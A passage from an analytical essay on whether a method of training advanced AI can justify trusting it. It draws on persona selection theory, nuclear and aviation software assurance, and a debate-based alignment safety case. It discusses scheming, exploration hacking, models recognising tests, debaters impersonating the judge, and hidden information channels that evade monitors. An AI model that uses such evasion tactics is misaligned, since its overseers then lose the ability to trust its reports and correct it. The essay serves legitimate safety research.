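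Other measurements may predict better. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. If this holds more widely, developers could learn something about how a round of training will affect alignment by examining the model beforehand, without having to judge the resulting model.

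### Characters learned from text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation for many of these results. Predicting text requires modeling the people in it, so a language model learns to simulate many characters. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and every training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is probably malicious or careless, but someone who writes them on request is being helpful. This fits Betley and colleagues' findings in both cases.

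The theory claims that training has an inductive bias toward reusing these characters rather than building a new source of goals from scratch. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted one set of forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. There is decent evidence for reuse. An internal feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment in GPT-4o is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that representations of four personas formed early in the training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, and stayed stable afterwards.

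If the theory is right, the counting argument should count the characters in the training text, and few of those would feign loyalty for years for the sake of paperclips, but the ones who would tend to be AIs. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal, which is a stock example in stories about AI takeover. They recommend adding stories about well-behaved AIs to the training text, and cite an experiment in which this improved behaviour. The failed inoculation is a reason for caution, because it also relied on documents and the resulting model only seemed to have absorbed the lesson.

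It is also unclear how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards the model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The model would then mislead users even though neither character lies. Checking that every character is honest would not reveal this problem, just as Yudkowsky's bureaucracy could go wrong even if everyone in it were good.

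There is some evidence that the Assistant's traits extend beyond the Assistant. In one test, a user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a task about poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. When the model continued the user's message, it gave heads an 88% chance and tails 1%. Across 50 variations, the version without Assistant training usually gave each side about even odds. The Assistant's preferences were affecting text the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. This could mean that the traits had spread to other characters, or that the network itself had acquired the preferences.

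Marks and colleagues think their theory could become less accurate as developers do more training after the text-prediction stage, although they hadn't seen this happen during 2025. Imitative amplification might also make the theory less accurate, for a different reason. In the first rounds, M imitates a person with a few assistants, and people like that have written plenty of text. By A[10], M may be imitating the combined work of thousands of copies, which is unlike any character in a book. If M stays honest because it reuses human characters, the theory gives the most support to the early rounds, which people could have checked anyway.

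### One bias behind every round

Evidence about inductive bias has an advantage over inspections because a bias in the training method affects the whole chain. Good evidence that imitation rarely produces schemers would raise confidence in all ten rounds at once, including those nobody can inspect. Any remaining doubt would also apply to all the rounds together. If Carlsmith's 25% were the chance that the method produces schemers at all, confidence in A[10] would be about 75%, and further rounds that merely looked successful wouldn't raise it.

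Hubinger's inspections are open to the same doubt. Because of his recursion problem, they are least reliable when M is already a schemer, which is the case they are meant to detect.

The bias could also change as the models improve. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker models, but a rate of about 50% in GPT-4.1, which is more capable than GPT-4o. Scheming in Carlsmith's sense requires a model to understand its own training, which the first models in a chain may not.

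Research on inductive bias already helps developers choose how to train. It gives them a reason to keep flawed answers out of the training data and to make sure each request explains the answer that follows, and they can record whether they did so at every round. The research is much less useful for deciding whether to trust the resulting model. Carlsmith's estimate differs from Belrose and Pope's by a factor of about 250, partly because Carlsmith's applies only to models already capable of scheming. The lower estimate would not justify putting A[10] in charge of a power grid.

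## Nuclear and aircraft software, where process stands in for tests

Engineers let software shut down reactors and fly airliners even though they can't test it enough to show that it is as reliable as they need. They rely partly on evidence about how it was developed. This is the best-documented case of people trusting a process when they can't fully check the product, so it is a natural precedent for trusting A[10] because of how its makers trained it.

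### Half a million years without a failure

The most critical equipment on an airliner must average less than one failure per billion hours. If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 99% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, testers need a failure-free run long enough that a program failing at exactly that rate would have only a 1% chance of completing it. This requires λt to equal the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6, so the run takes 4.6 billion hours, about 525,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 525 years.

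In 1993 Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. One shortcut they considered was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment the rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%, but on that trend the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

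Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, any two should fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence predicts. They could discover this only because the failures were common enough to see. Butler and Finelli conclude that such experiments can refute independence but can't establish it for software that has to be extremely reliable.

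The severity of the problem depends on how often the system has to act. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs every second. A reactor's protection system has to act only in emergencies, which may be years apart, and testers can simulate those one after another. About 46,000 simulated emergencies without a failure give 99% confidence that the system will fail in fewer than one in 10,000 emergencies. That figure comes from *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion with the same confidence would take about 4.6 billion simulated emergencies.

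Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined combining testing with other evidence, such as backup systems and good engineering practice. The combination supported stronger claims than any one source, but often fell several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. In a retrospective on that paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt was now whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program that checked the test results was correct.

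### What aviation asks for instead

Aviation regulators accept DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011. It grades software by the worst effect a failure could have, and sets more objectives for the more dangerous grades.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
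| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None on safety | 0 |

Most of the objectives concern checking. Developers have to show that their requirements are consistent, that every piece of code traces back to a requirement, and that tests cover both the requirements and the code. At level A, someone other than the author has to do much of this checking, and the tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. The testers need one case where both conditions are true, one where only the first is true, and one where only the second is true.

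DO-178C doesn't assign software a failure rate or give guidance on predicting one from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason, which is that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini described the previous version, DO-178B, more harshly. In their paraphrase, aviation requires a very low failure probability, can't prove that anyone has achieved it, and so adopts "some other, insufficient method of certification". They admit that some people called this paraphrase a caricature.

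Compliance with DO-178C is good evidence that the code implements its requirements with few mistakes, but much weaker evidence that the requirements were right. Flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX was following its requirements when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. The two resulting crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

### Whether a good process makes a good product

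John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, criticised this reliance on process in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001). Standards recommended stricter practices for more dangerous software, but there was little evidence that the stricter practices produced fewer dangerous failures. He wanted developers to identify the ways their particular product could cause harm, then produce evidence about each one. The US National Academies have made the related point that an organisation with the best process can still produce seriously flawed software.

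His York colleagues Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly accepted much of this in *Process and Product Certification Arguments* (2006), but argued that evidence about the product also depends on process. A test report is weak evidence if the testers were incompetent, ran the wrong version or used a faulty tool. They therefore wanted safety arguments to include reasons to trust each piece of product evidence, instead of a general claim of compliance with a standard. This seems the better position. A developer who reports that A[10] passed an inspection also has to show that the inspection tool works on models like A[10], and that nobody trained A[10] against it.

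Careful development aims to leave no faults at all, so Littlewood and Strigini treat a record of it as evidence that the software may be perfect, but not as direct evidence of how often the software fails if it is imperfect. Evidence of this kind could justify the 50% prior chance of a faultless method in the earlier ten-round calculation.

Getting from "may be perfect" to 50% is the difficult step. As of 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help. Engineers weren't even recording how often formally "proved" properties of programs later turned out to be false. If software engineers couldn't measure how well their own methods worked after decades of use, a number for a new way of training AI would be mostly guesswork.

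### Two kinds of evidence at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, uses a computer to decide when to shut down its reactor. In 1991, while the station was under construction, the government told Parliament that inspectors would not let the software operate until the owner had made an acceptable safety case. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectors wanted excellence of production, independent assessment of the design and comprehensive testing.

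UK nuclear regulation still divides the case for safety software into two parts. "Production excellence" covers how the supplier specified, wrote and tested the system. In "independent confidence-building", people independent of the supplier examine the finished product, preferably using different methods. They may analyse the source code without running it, or test the system in thousands of simulated emergencies. At Hinkley Point C, under construction in Somerset, the independent check has to be complete before any fuel goes into the reactors. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) reported that the engineering firm Atkins is using a code-analysis tool that assessors also used at Sizewell B.

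A failure in the second part counts against the first. If independent checkers find a significant number of faults, ONR requires the operator to correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system works. An AI developer following this rule who found deception in A[7] couldn't just train it away and carry on to A[8], because the discovery would cast doubt on the method that produced A[7], and therefore on A[1] to A[6] as well.

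Even with both parts in place, inspectors limit how much credit the software gets. They start by assuming that a computer-based system may fail in about three emergencies out of ten, and the operator has to justify anything better. For any single system, the operator can normally claim no better than one failure in 10,000. Inspectors are also wary of operators who add up small amounts of credit from many weak systems, since the systems may share a fault. They expect the total claim for such systems to be no better than about one failure in ten, however many there are.

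Sizewell B needed protection that would fail no more than once in ten million emergencies, far beyond the limit for one computer. Its designers added a second protection system made of simple hardware with no software. Typical figures were one failure in 1,000 for the computer and one in 10,000 for the hardware, and multiplying them gives one in ten million. The multiplication assumes that the two systems don't tend to fail in the same emergencies, which is easier to believe of a computer and simple hardware than of two computers. According to ONR's guide, showing that two complex computer systems fail independently is an open question, despite significant research.

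### Why the second part needs different assumptions

The same problem of shared failure affects arguments. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives the example of a protection system that handles 4,603 simulated emergencies without failing. If the simulation is realistic, this gives 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies. If the assessor is only 99% sure that the simulation is realistic, and gives the claim no credit if it isn't, the doubt about the claim roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. More emergencies from the same simulator can't bring that doubt below 1%, because they don't test whether the simulation is realistic.

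A second argument can reduce the remaining doubt if it doesn't depend on the simulator being realistic. One candidate is a mathematical proof that the code matches its specification. But the proof assumes the specification is right, and the testers may have used the same specification to decide which answers to accept. If the specification omits a type of accident, the program can pass both checks and still fail when that accident happens.

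Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled this combination of proof and testing. In one fairly plausible example, adding the proof reduced the doubt left after testing to a third. They also found cases where a successful proof lowered overall confidence. This could happen if a wrong specification were easier to satisfy than a right one, because a successful proof would then be a reason to suspect the specification, and so the tests too. They don't claim to know how often this happens with real assessors and systems.

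Using different people is not always enough either. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of physicists' estimates of constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists were overconfident in their estimates, even though they were checking one another's work around the world.

Iterated amplification does badly by this standard. The production evidence for A[10] would be its training record and reasons to think that such training preserves alignment. The main examiner of the finished model would be a person working with copies of A[9], which was trained by the same method. Separating the two kinds of evidence as ONR does would require a check that still works if A[9] is misaligned, such as an interpretability tool tested on models from outside the series.

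### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All fourteen people on board died. Fuel had probably reached an exposed part of a pipe carrying very hot air. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had largely prepared the Ministry of Defence's safety case for the Nimrod in the preceding few years. That safety case should have identified this danger.

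In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. Writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise to document that belief. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading the reports properly.

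The safety case was circular because the people who prepared it decided how hard to look for hazards based on their belief that the aircraft was safe, and others then took the finished case as evidence that it was safe. Thirty years of flying provided real evidence about common failures, but much weaker evidence about a rare combination of leaking fuel and a hot pipe, which was the kind of hazard the search was supposed to find.

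The Nimrod had both parts of a two-part approach, including an independent adviser, so the right structure doesn't protect against failure if nobody expects to find a problem. Someone reviewing round eight of an induction could make the same mistake by assuming that rounds one to seven preserved alignment and treating an odd result in A[8] as a fault in the test.

### Where the analogy fails

Engineers trust aircraft software partly because of its record. Airliners have flown with software developed under DO-178 or its successors since the 1980s, and investigators have rarely blamed an accident on code that departed from its requirements. The industry has always applied the 71 objectives in bundles, alongside trained pilots and backup systems, so this record shows that the whole arrangement works well but not which objectives matter.

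AI training has a service record too, since more than a billion people use its products, but it lacks a long record for a stable method. Developers change their methods from one generation to the next, and the systems in use are less capable than the ones whose safety is in question. Years of harmless chatbot conversations are weak evidence about whether A[10] would behave well with the power to disable its overseers.

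A more serious difference is that aircraft software doesn't adapt to its tests. Given the same inputs and internal state, a flight control program does the same thing in a laboratory as in the air. It can behave differently under test only if someone writes code to make it do so. Volkswagen's engineers wrote such code for diesel cars, which cut their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. Honest developers and independent code reviewers are a reasonable defence against that kind of cheating, because a person has to write the code and reviewers can then find it.

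A capable model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. This also undermines reliability estimates based on failure-free tests. ONR accepts statistical testing only if the tests are representative of real emergencies, and a simulated emergency is not fully representative if the system can tell that it is simulated.

AI developers also can't trace a model's behaviour back to requirements in the way DO-178C demands. An assessor can ask why a line of flight software exists and expect an answer, but nobody can give one for most of the weights in a large network. Process evidence for software works partly because a person can check the output of each stage, including the final product, against the stage before. An AI training record can show which data the developers used and in what order, but not what the model learned.

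### Alignment plausibility in medicine

A recent proposal for medical AI would nevertheless give a structured rationale a formal role in regulation. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) is about chatbots that people use for mental health support. Developers test how these respond to acute crises, such as a user mentioning suicide. Other harms build up over weeks, for example when a user comes to depend on the chatbot or it keeps agreeing with a distorted belief. No single message looks dangerous, and data on long-term outcomes are scarce.

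They propose that a developer argue for such a product at three levels, modeled on how society oversees human therapists. The developer first specifies the values the product should follow, drawing on professional codes of ethics, and then shows that training gave the model those values. Finally, it monitors the product in use, as a supervisor monitors a therapist, and revises the values or the training if something goes wrong. If the three levels together are consistent with good outcomes, and tests before and after release support them, the product has "alignment plausibility".

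The name comes from biological plausibility, the requirement to explain how a medical product could produce its claimed effect. For instance, the maker of a cuffless blood-pressure monitor might show how its light sensor tracks blood flow. Williams and colleagues admit that the comparison is uneven, because physiology is a mature science and the measurement of alignment is not. They still want regulators to adopt the standard now, to give developers a reason to build the missing tools. Regulators would then demand stronger arguments as the science improves.

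The history of medicine gives reason not to trust a plausible mechanism too much. In the 1980s doctors gave drugs such as flecainide to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats. The irregular beats predicted sudden death and the drugs suppressed them, so the treatment made sense. Researchers later compared the drugs with a placebo in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, and more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo.

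The claim that training instils the specified values is also the least secure of the three, for a reason Williams and colleagues themselves give. Developers often use one language model to judge whether another follows the written values. If the same commercial incentives shaped both models, alignment is "effectively supervising itself". The monitoring level could catch the resulting errors, but only if it measures how patients are doing without relying on those models.

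That is at least feasible for a therapy chatbot. A regulator could approve it for a small group of patients, have clinicians follow them for a year and withdraw it if the patients got worse. The initial rationale would only have to justify a cautious trial. For a model that could do irreversible damage in its first week, approval would have to depend almost entirely on the initial rationale, because the outcome data would arrive too late.

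## The debate-based safety case for alignment

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, outlines how an AI company might argue that an AI doing research inside the company won't sabotage that research. It is the fullest example of an argument for alignment laid out as a safety case. It proposes a restriction similar to a regulator limiting a therapy chatbot to a small trial and watching what happens to the patients, but for a system that could do far more damage.

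*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sorted the arguments a developer could make into four categories. In an inability argument, the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe. In a control argument, it might try, but safeguards would stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, it could cause a catastrophe but won't. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that people already have reason to trust. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to need the later categories as systems became more capable. By early 2025 researchers had sketched cases for inability and control. The debate-based case by Buhl and colleagues was the first detailed sketch for trustworthiness, and the first whose central evidence is theory about training instead of test results.

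### A researcher in a sealed datacentre

Debate is a training method that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. One AI, Alice, answers a question, another, Bob, attacks the answer, and a human judge's verdict determines both debaters' rewards. Suppose Alice has written a large program. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value, Alice traces the calculation, and Bob disputes a single step that depends on a software library. The judge can then settle the dispute by checking which version of the library is installed, without understanding the rest of the program.

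Like amplification, debate breaks a hard question into easier ones, but it follows only one branch. Buhl and colleagues compare this to a game of Go, which follows only one of an enormous number of possible sequences of moves but still gives evidence of who plays better.

In their scenario the trained system works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a research question, the system works for perhaps twelve hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and it sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. (A second copy, which can't run code, gives the developers advice and would need a similar safety case of its own.) The argument has four main claims:

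1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays the game well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the system is in use, because training continues.
4. The setting is safe enough that the remaining errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

"Honest" in this sketch means giving correct answers. This is different from intent alignment, because a system can mean well and still be wrong, or be hostile and still answer correctly nearly all the time. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument could be classed as a control argument as much as an alignment one. They think a proven limit on errors would be a good reason to give some credence to something like intent alignment, but the proof doesn't include that inference.

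### Whether the system has learned to play

Playing well means reaching an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy. Developers can directly observe that training has stopped bringing improvements, but not whether there is a better strategy that the system never tried.

Buhl and colleagues would use a proof to show that good strategies exist for debaters with realistic computing power. It is much less certain that ordinary training would find them. Computers can quickly solve such games when someone can list all the strategies in a table, but nobody can do that for a large neural network. Buhl and colleagues guess that the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some rewarding strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use a good objection that he wants to keep hidden.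 They call this guess "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for its evidence blank.

There is some experimental evidence for this danger. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) found that models deliberately trained to resist reinforcement learning could do so, although monitoring could detect them.

The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the system isn't passing up substantial rewards. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her rewards hold up, she was probably already playing well. This test is weaker if one model plays both parts, because Bob might also hold back, which would leave her rewards intact. Another idea is to let a trusted model make many attempts at a task and keep the best, which gives a lower bound on the reward a search should be able to find. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get a robust guarantee,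 but they have replaced the question of whether the system has hidden motives with the question of whether it is missing rewards, which is easier to define and perhaps to measure.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from actual training. The experiment trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. One debater, Alice, wrote a solution, the other, Bob, criticised it, and the judge decided whether Alice's final answer was right. After about 40% of training, later versions of the debaters no longer did consistently better against earlier ones, which suggests the game had stabilised.

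Debate training had not reached the best the model could do. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only her solution and 77.3% when training used the true answers. Kenton and colleagues don't know why debate fell short. Training may have missed a better equilibrium, or the equilibrium of this game may not fully reward correctness. They could see the shortfall only because they had the true answers, which a developer using debate on open research questions would not have.

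They also prompted Alice to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and the model reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is encouraging, but they call it a relatively mild test, since a prompt is probably easier to override than an aim it has learned.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Even if training has worked and both debaters play well, Bob may lose to a false argument if neither debater can find the flaw in it. Researchers call such an argument an obfuscated argument, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example using prime numbers.

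Let x be the product of two enormous primes. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into 1,000 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows x is not prime, so he knows that one of the ranges contains a factor. But finding out which one would take more computation than either of them has. If Bob has to pick the range, he will almost certainly pick the wrong one and lose the debate.

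In prover-estimator debate, Bob instead gives probabilities. He can say that x is almost certainly not prime and that each range has a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. These statements are consistent because he expects exactly one range to contain a factor but doesn't know which. Alice earns rewards by showing that a probability is too high or too low, and she doesn't know where the factor is either.

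But Bob can also defeat some true arguments by expressing a little doubt about every step. Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose she argues that most of 99 studies support a drug. If 66 do, at least 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, a single mistake is enough, so ρ is 50. The argument about prime numbers is even less stable, because an error in any one of its 1,000 ranges ruins it.

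A true claim needs only one stable argument. If x were prime, Alice could cite the results of many runs of a standard randomised test, where a few mistakes wouldn't matter. Nobody knows how many questions in AI research have stable arguments, and Buhl and colleagues also provide no evidence on this. If a question has none, the method gives no useful answer, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

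For stable arguments, a theorem guarantees an honest and capable Alice an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate d levels deep, whatever Bob does. Against a suitable Bob, any Alice's average payoff is at most that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the honest Alice's expected payoff is at least 1/256. An Alice who is right 90% of the time averages at most 0.9/256 against a suitable Bob, ignoring the error term.

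So developers could in principle learn from Alice's average payoff whether she is answering correctly, without knowing any of the answers. This is the closest the sketch comes to a substitute for direct verification. But the difference in this example is just 0.0004, and the limit applies only if Bob is close to the best opponent for this Alice. If Bob is weak or holding back, Alice could score well with wrong answers, so the theorem can't replace the exploration guarantee.

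The protocol was still unpublished when Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch. Three of the paper's authors later found and fixed an error in how an early version of the theorem's proof defined stability, and the July 2026 version has the corrected proof. Anyone with the right training can check a proof, but there is no way yet to check a model's motives.

Li, Xun and colleagues have since found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems (*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, 2026). Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of her subclaims at random for further debate. Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug, when most don't. At least 17 of her 66 claims must then be false, so a random pick has at least a one in four chance of being false. Over three such levels, there is at least a one in 64 chance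 of picking a false claim every time and ending on one that a person can judge. About 293 independent debates would then catch her with 99% probability, while a full search would have to examine 970,299 claims.

This Bob doesn't need any idea of where the flaw is. Developers can calculate how he should choose, so the argument depends somewhat less on the claim that training has found good strategies. The guarantee also applies to each question separately, whereas the earlier one held on average. Honest play is best for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only returns answers. To handle less stable arguments, researchers would have to assume something about how people judge.

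### The people at the bottom of the tree

All these theorems assume that the human judge's answers are correct. Buhl and colleagues expect this assumption to be one of the hardest parts of the case to support. Random mistakes should average out over training, but training rewards the debaters for exploiting systematic ones. Human judges are also slow, so the sketch uses a model that imitates them, and the imitation must also be accurate.

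People can be poor judges of unfamiliar subjects even with the help of a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. These were short debates about whole questions, but the sketch needs people to judge only the small questions at the end of a debate, where their accuracy could be much higher. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall was not statistically significant.

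In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of models, in which a weaker model judged a stronger one's answers to coding or logic problems. A critic helped the judge in three pairs, mainly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Developers can test for both conditions before training, at least on problems with known answers. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs.

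Training makes a judge's weaknesses matter more. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, when Alice had no opponent, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training she did so in almost every answer. She didn't learn to do this when Bob was present. But without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticisms. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it kept Bob from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In an unrestricted game like theirs, playing well doesn't imply honesty, so the second claim is false.

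### Living with the remaining errors

A system might be honest in training and change later, because the work is different or because it was only waiting for training to end. Buhl and colleagues respond that developers should keep training the system while it is in use, by running debates on every action it takes and retraining it on the results. This largely removes the difference between testing and real use that Santos-Grueiro's deceptive model depended on.

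Developers can check directly that the retraining happens on schedule and reaches every copy, but confirming that the error rate stays low is harder because they would be using debates to look for the errors that debates miss.

Let m be the most damage one decision can do, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows no faster than mk√T, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time. If the trained system still errs in a share ε′ of cases, these errors can add a loss of up to about mε′T, which grows in proportion to T. Online training can therefore keep errors from becoming more common, but it can't remove the ones that debate fails to penalise.

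The fourth claim is that the company can tolerate these errors. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the system chooses each error to do as much harm as it can. They consider false research, malicious code hidden in the results, and escape from the datacentre, but work out the argument only for false research. Sabotaging a paper would take at least some number Z of bad actions within one run, and the low error rate is supposed to make that many very unlikely.

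Suppose a run involves 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.001, and Z is 50. The expected number of errors is then 10. If errors are independent, the chance of 50 or more is less than one in a billion billion. But if errors can cluster, an average of 10 guarantees only that the chance is at most one in five. A scheming system would have an incentive to concentrate its errors in one run. The argument therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, not just on the average over many runs.

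Each paper also has to pass several debates before anyone uses it, which helps only if the same flaws don't get through every debate. Engineers can inspect the datacentre's isolation and resets directly. Z is an expert's estimate, and it could fall as continued training makes the system more capable.

Some harmful behavior might not count as an error. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes a debater that shifts its estimates by too little to affect the verdict. These shifts can carry information about something unrelated to the question, and the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A consistency check across rounds makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the broader problem that a paper could mislead its readers over time without containing any false statements.

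If a single action could be disastrous, the claims about online training and tolerable errors both fail. Buhl and colleagues hope the sketch could still justify using an early system, under careful restrictions, for research on aligning later ones.

### What the blank spaces are worth

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". Even if the four claims were independent, a company would need to be about 98.7% sure of each to be 95% sure of all four, and nobody could justify that figure for the claim about equilibrium. The claims also share assumptions. For example, if human judges make systematic mistakes, thorough exploration only helps the debaters find and exploit those mistakes, and online training keeps rewarding them for it.

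The structure is still more useful than the 2018 induction. Christiano needed informed oversight and perfect reliability at every round. Buhl and colleagues still need something like informed oversight, which debate is supposed to provide. But they choose a setting that tolerates mistakes, so they can replace perfect reliability with an error rate below a stated limit. Researchers can use theorems or experiments to help assess whether the error rate meets that limit.

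The sketch's list of gaps has also been useful to other researchers. Jang and colleagues cite the sketch as a reason to study exploration hacking, and Elasky and colleagues present their experiments as a test of one of its requirements. This supports the view that an unverified argument can be used to organise evidence. It doesn't directly support the conclusion that a system is safe, because identifying missing evidence doesn't supply it.

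### An objection from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the practice. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when they start developing the system. They identify hazards, remove the ones they can, reduce the rest, and record who accepts the remaining risk. They keep the case up to date until the system is retired. Most alignment safety cases instead concentrate on whether to release a finished model.

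Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout their development, with testing as only one step. They warn that AI safety cases could become paperwork that confirms what a company already believes, as the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft did. They also argue that if AI developers don't use the methods that made safety cases work in other industries, those industries' record is no reason to trust AI safety cases.

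The critics include the debate sketch in their literature survey but don't examine it in detail. Some of their criticism fits the sketch poorly, because its main evidence is about how developers train the system, and that training continues throughout use. Other criticisms fit well. Buhl and colleagues start from a model that has already learned from large amounts of text, so they don't consider hazards that developers could have removed during that earlier training. They also work through only one of three threats and don't say who would accept the remaining risk. Their stated aim partly answers these criticisms, because they offer the sketch as a way to find missing evidence, not as grounds for using a real system.

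Better practice would probably catch some omissions, but it wouldn't solve the hardest problems. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept what remains as residual risk. Those figures come from tests, so they are reliable only if the model behaves the same way outside testing. Listing exploration hacking in a hazard log would remind developers to consider it, but they would still need a way to rule it out.

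### The amplification argument as a safety case

The same method works on iterated amplification. If the top claim is that using A[10] for a stated purpose won't cause an unacceptable outcome, a developer would need to support at least six claims.

| Claim | Evidence a developer could offer | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A[0] is aligned. | Tests of a weak model whose work people can judge | A way to confirm its motives |
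| 2. If A[n] is aligned, so is a person working with its copies. | Puzzles that a program always split correctly | Signs that people can split real tasks without introducing harmful optimisation |
| 3. If that team is aligned, so is the model distilled from it. | Experiments on inherited traits, and research on inductive bias | Signs that good intent survives as a whole, including in large models |
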